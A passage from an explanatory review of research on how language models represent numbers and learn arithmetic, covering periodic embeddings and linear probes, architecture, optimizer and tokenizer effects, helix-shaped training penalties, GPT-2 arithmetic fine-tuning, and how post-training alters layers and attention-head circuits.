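All versions, including the one with resampled numbers, produced nearly the same peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The frequencies of numbers in ordinary text have these periods, so a model can acquire the peaks without learning anything about how numbers relate to one another.

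### Architecture, optimizer and tokenizer

Size and text are not the only things that differ between released models. Fu and colleagues also varied the architecture and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are networks of similar size that read text in sequence and carry a compact memory forward. The table gives the score for the last digit:

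| Architecture | AdamW optimizer | Muon optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

Switching the optimizer raised the transformer's score by 13 points but lowered Mamba-2's by 3, so the optimizer's effect depended on the architecture. An LSTM, an older kind of sequential network, stayed near chance with either 4 or 12 layers, but adding a residual stream like a transformer's raised its score to 39.

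The tokenizer mattered most when the researchers trained networks on addition alone. If it groups digits in threes, 226,418 + 68,907 splits into two smaller sums. The last groups give 418 + 907 = 1,325, so the network writes 325 and carries 1. The first groups then give 226 + 68 + 1 = 295. Each group of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000, and with either optimizer the networks learned nearly perfect representations of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

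Sums that fit into single tokens put no such pressure on the network, and the probes stayed near chance on them. With AdamW, the network learned to solve new sums from one random initialization but not from another. When the researchers tested six-digit addition with two tokenizers, remainders were readable only with the one that split numbers into groups. The periods also depended on the number base. Training in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, whereas training in base 16 produced none.

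### When a peak is no use to a linear probe

Fu and colleagues prove that a periodic peak is necessary for a linear probe but not sufficient. Let T be the period and Φ the total strength of the embeddings' waves that repeat every T numbers. The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ = 0, no linear probe can read the remainder after division by T better than chance.
2. However large Φ is, there are embeddings for which no linear probe does better than chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

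The first part holds because Φ measures how far apart the average embeddings of the T groups lie. If it is zero, the numbers ending in 7 have the same average embedding as those ending in 8. The second part follows from an example that places every number n on a single line:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 47 lies at 35.12, 57 at 35.15 and 48 at 40.12. Numbers with the same last digit cluster together, and a probe can separate the clusters. With B = 31, 47 lies at 159, 57 at 190 and 48 at 164, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe for ten classes can cut a line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy on the numbers from 0 to 999 can't exceed 10.9%. The peak at period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on A.

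Something similar happened in the LSTM. Its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

### From probe scores to arithmetic

In the released models that Fu and colleagues probed, it is easy to mistake a difference in training for an effect of size. The score for remainders after division by 3 rises from 34.3 in Llama-3.2-1B to 73.7 in Llama-3.2-3B and 99.8 in Llama-3-8B. But Mamba-2.8B, which is smaller than Llama-3.2-3B, scores 99.4. GPT-2 XL has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and was trained on the same text, but neither scores above chance.

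A probe score doesn't measure robustness, because it describes a number's embedding before the model has calculated anything or processed any change in wording. OLMo 2 32B, for example, adds accurately even though a probe performed poorly on its embeddings.

Fu and colleagues also tested behaviour. They took two models, one trained on the original text and one on text with resampled numbers, and fine-tuned both to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text learned much faster, so what a model learns about numbers from ordinary text does help it learn to add. But resampling destroys all the information the text contains about numbers, including their sizes, and they tested no intermediate case, so the result doesn't show that readable last digits caused the faster learning. They also didn't test a change of format.

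Training data can also determine whether a network develops spare pathways. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical transformers on two artificial languages with the same surface statistics. In one language, a hidden topic linked distant parts of each sequence, and networks trained on it compensated more for ablated layers. The experiment involved no arithmetic, but its design would suit a study of whether redundancy comes from model size or training data.

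### Supplying the geometry during training

*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* changed the number representations directly, without changing the training text. It added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty falls as the similarity between the model's representations of each pair of numbers approaches the similarity between the corresponding points on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. It applied to the numbers in the addition problems, and only between 5% and 40% of the way through training.

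The table gives accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over training and over eight random starts:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | With the helix |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

At 53 million parameters, adding the helix raised the score by more than 50 points, far more than any increase in size did. Because the figures are averages over training, a model that learns early scores higher. With four times as much text, the smallest model reached 68.7% without the helix and 85.1% with it.

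Shuffling the numbers' positions on the helix removed the benefit, so the extra penalty alone doesn't explain it. In another comparison, the researchers tested Fu and colleagues' distinction by fine-tuning an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B on two-digit addition with different target shapes. The full helix raised accuracy by 29.5 points. A shape with the same periodic peaks but no readable remainders lowered it by 2.4, and a target that required only readable remainders raised it by 7.3. Readable remainders help, but most of the gain depends on the rest of the helix's geometry.

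The helix helps only in some cases. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on three operations together, it improved addition by 13.0 points and subtraction by 18.9 points but made multiplication 11.8 points worse. It also stopped helping once a model had largely learned addition. For the small models, splitting numbers into digits sped up learning about as much as the best version of the helix did, and combining the two added little.

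Whether larger models benefit more depends on what the researchers held fixed. When every model was trained on 300 million tokens with 7% arithmetic, the gain tended to grow between 53 million and 1.07 billion parameters, mainly because the unaided models got weaker. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the non-embedding parameters, the gain showed no consistent trend. At one ratio of text to parameters, it fell from 64.4 points at 190 million parameters to 13.0 at 1.07 billion.

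### A real grid of three GPT-2 models

Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, varied both model size and training data, although they did not set out to separate their effects. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes, all pretrained on the same text, on about 175,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. In a second version, they first trained the models on nearly 1.3 million calculations generated by a program.

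The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of word problems with varied structures that should defeat models that ignore the question:

| Model | GSM8K, solutions only | GSM8K, with calculations | SVAMP, solutions only | SVAMP, with calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.8% | 19.6% | 17.9% | 22.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21.4% | 25.9% | 18.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.9% | 24.3% | 22.3% | 30.2% |

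On GSM8K, the calculations added 4.4 to 4.8 points at every size, so the gain barely depended on model size. On SVAMP, they added 4.6 points to the smallest model and nearly 8 points to each of the two larger ones. SVAMP has 1,000 problems, so chance could explain a difference of about 3 points between gains. Moving from the smallest model to the largest without the calculations added 4.4 points on SVAMP, about as much as the calculations added to the smallest model.

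The effect of the calculations also depended on the other training data. With only 6,961 original solutions instead of the larger set, the calculations raised the smallest model's SVAMP accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered the largest model's by 1.7. Gangwar and colleagues think that specialising in arithmetic made the GPT-2 models harder to adapt to another task.

Models that started with the calculations had more training overall, so the grid doesn't separate the effect of the data's content from that of its amount. A fair control would train for the same number of steps on text without calculations. In a separate experiment, Gangwar and colleagues mixed the calculations into a general set of instructions. Models trained on this mixture were more robust to new and longer numbers than models trained on the instructions alone.

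No published study appears to have varied model size and pretraining data independently and then counted how often answers flip between paired versions of the same arithmetic problems. Existing comparisons measure accuracy on new sums or on a different set of word problems. It therefore remains unknown how much of the robustness to new wording comes from model size.

### What post-training changes

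Released models also differ in their post-training, which may alter the circuits formed during pretraining. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tests four variants each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by removing one layer at a time. The variants are the base model, an instruction-trained one, one trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) and one trained by reinforcement learning.

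The same layers mattered most in every variant: layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing such layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60% to 80%, while removing a layer lowered accuracy on factual questions by at most 10% to 30%. The Llama result fits the circuit studies well. Feucht and colleagues located the addition in layer 18, and Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last position collects the numbers in layers 15 and 16.

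The experiment shows that the same layers remain important after post-training, but the computation within them may have changed. Setting a whole layer to zero is also a crude form of ablation.

Studies that examine smaller parts of a model find more change from fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five mathematical tasks it initially performed poorly on. At each stage of fine-tuning, they extracted a circuit from the top 5% of connections. In the three tasks they highlight, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components, and the new components were mostly in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the connections between existing components more than it replaced the components.

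Fine-tuning may change a model's mechanism less when the model can already do the task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to choose a later year and found much the same circuit as before, with its main attention head behaving the same way.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that post-training adds attention heads to the circuits of reasoning models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions, many new heads appeared in its circuits, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. Reinforcement learning added few heads, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated. In distilled models, about two-thirds of the original heads and all the MLP layers remained in the circuit. These changes in heads are compatible with the stable layers that Nepal and colleagues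 found, since a layer can gain or lose heads without becoming less important.

It is less clear that the new heads do mathematics. Park and colleagues found them by comparing how a reasoning model begins an answer ("Okay, so I have this problem") with how the base model begins. This comparison would also pick out heads that control the style of the opening. Removing the new heads from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

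Testing single sums would avoid both the difference in style and the small number of problems. Researchers could give a base model and its post-trained versions the same additions in digits and in words, then swap the activity of layers 15 to 18 between the models. If a post-trained version made fewer errors on number words, and the base model's activity worked as well in it as its own, post-training would have improved some other stage, such as reading the problem or writing the answer.
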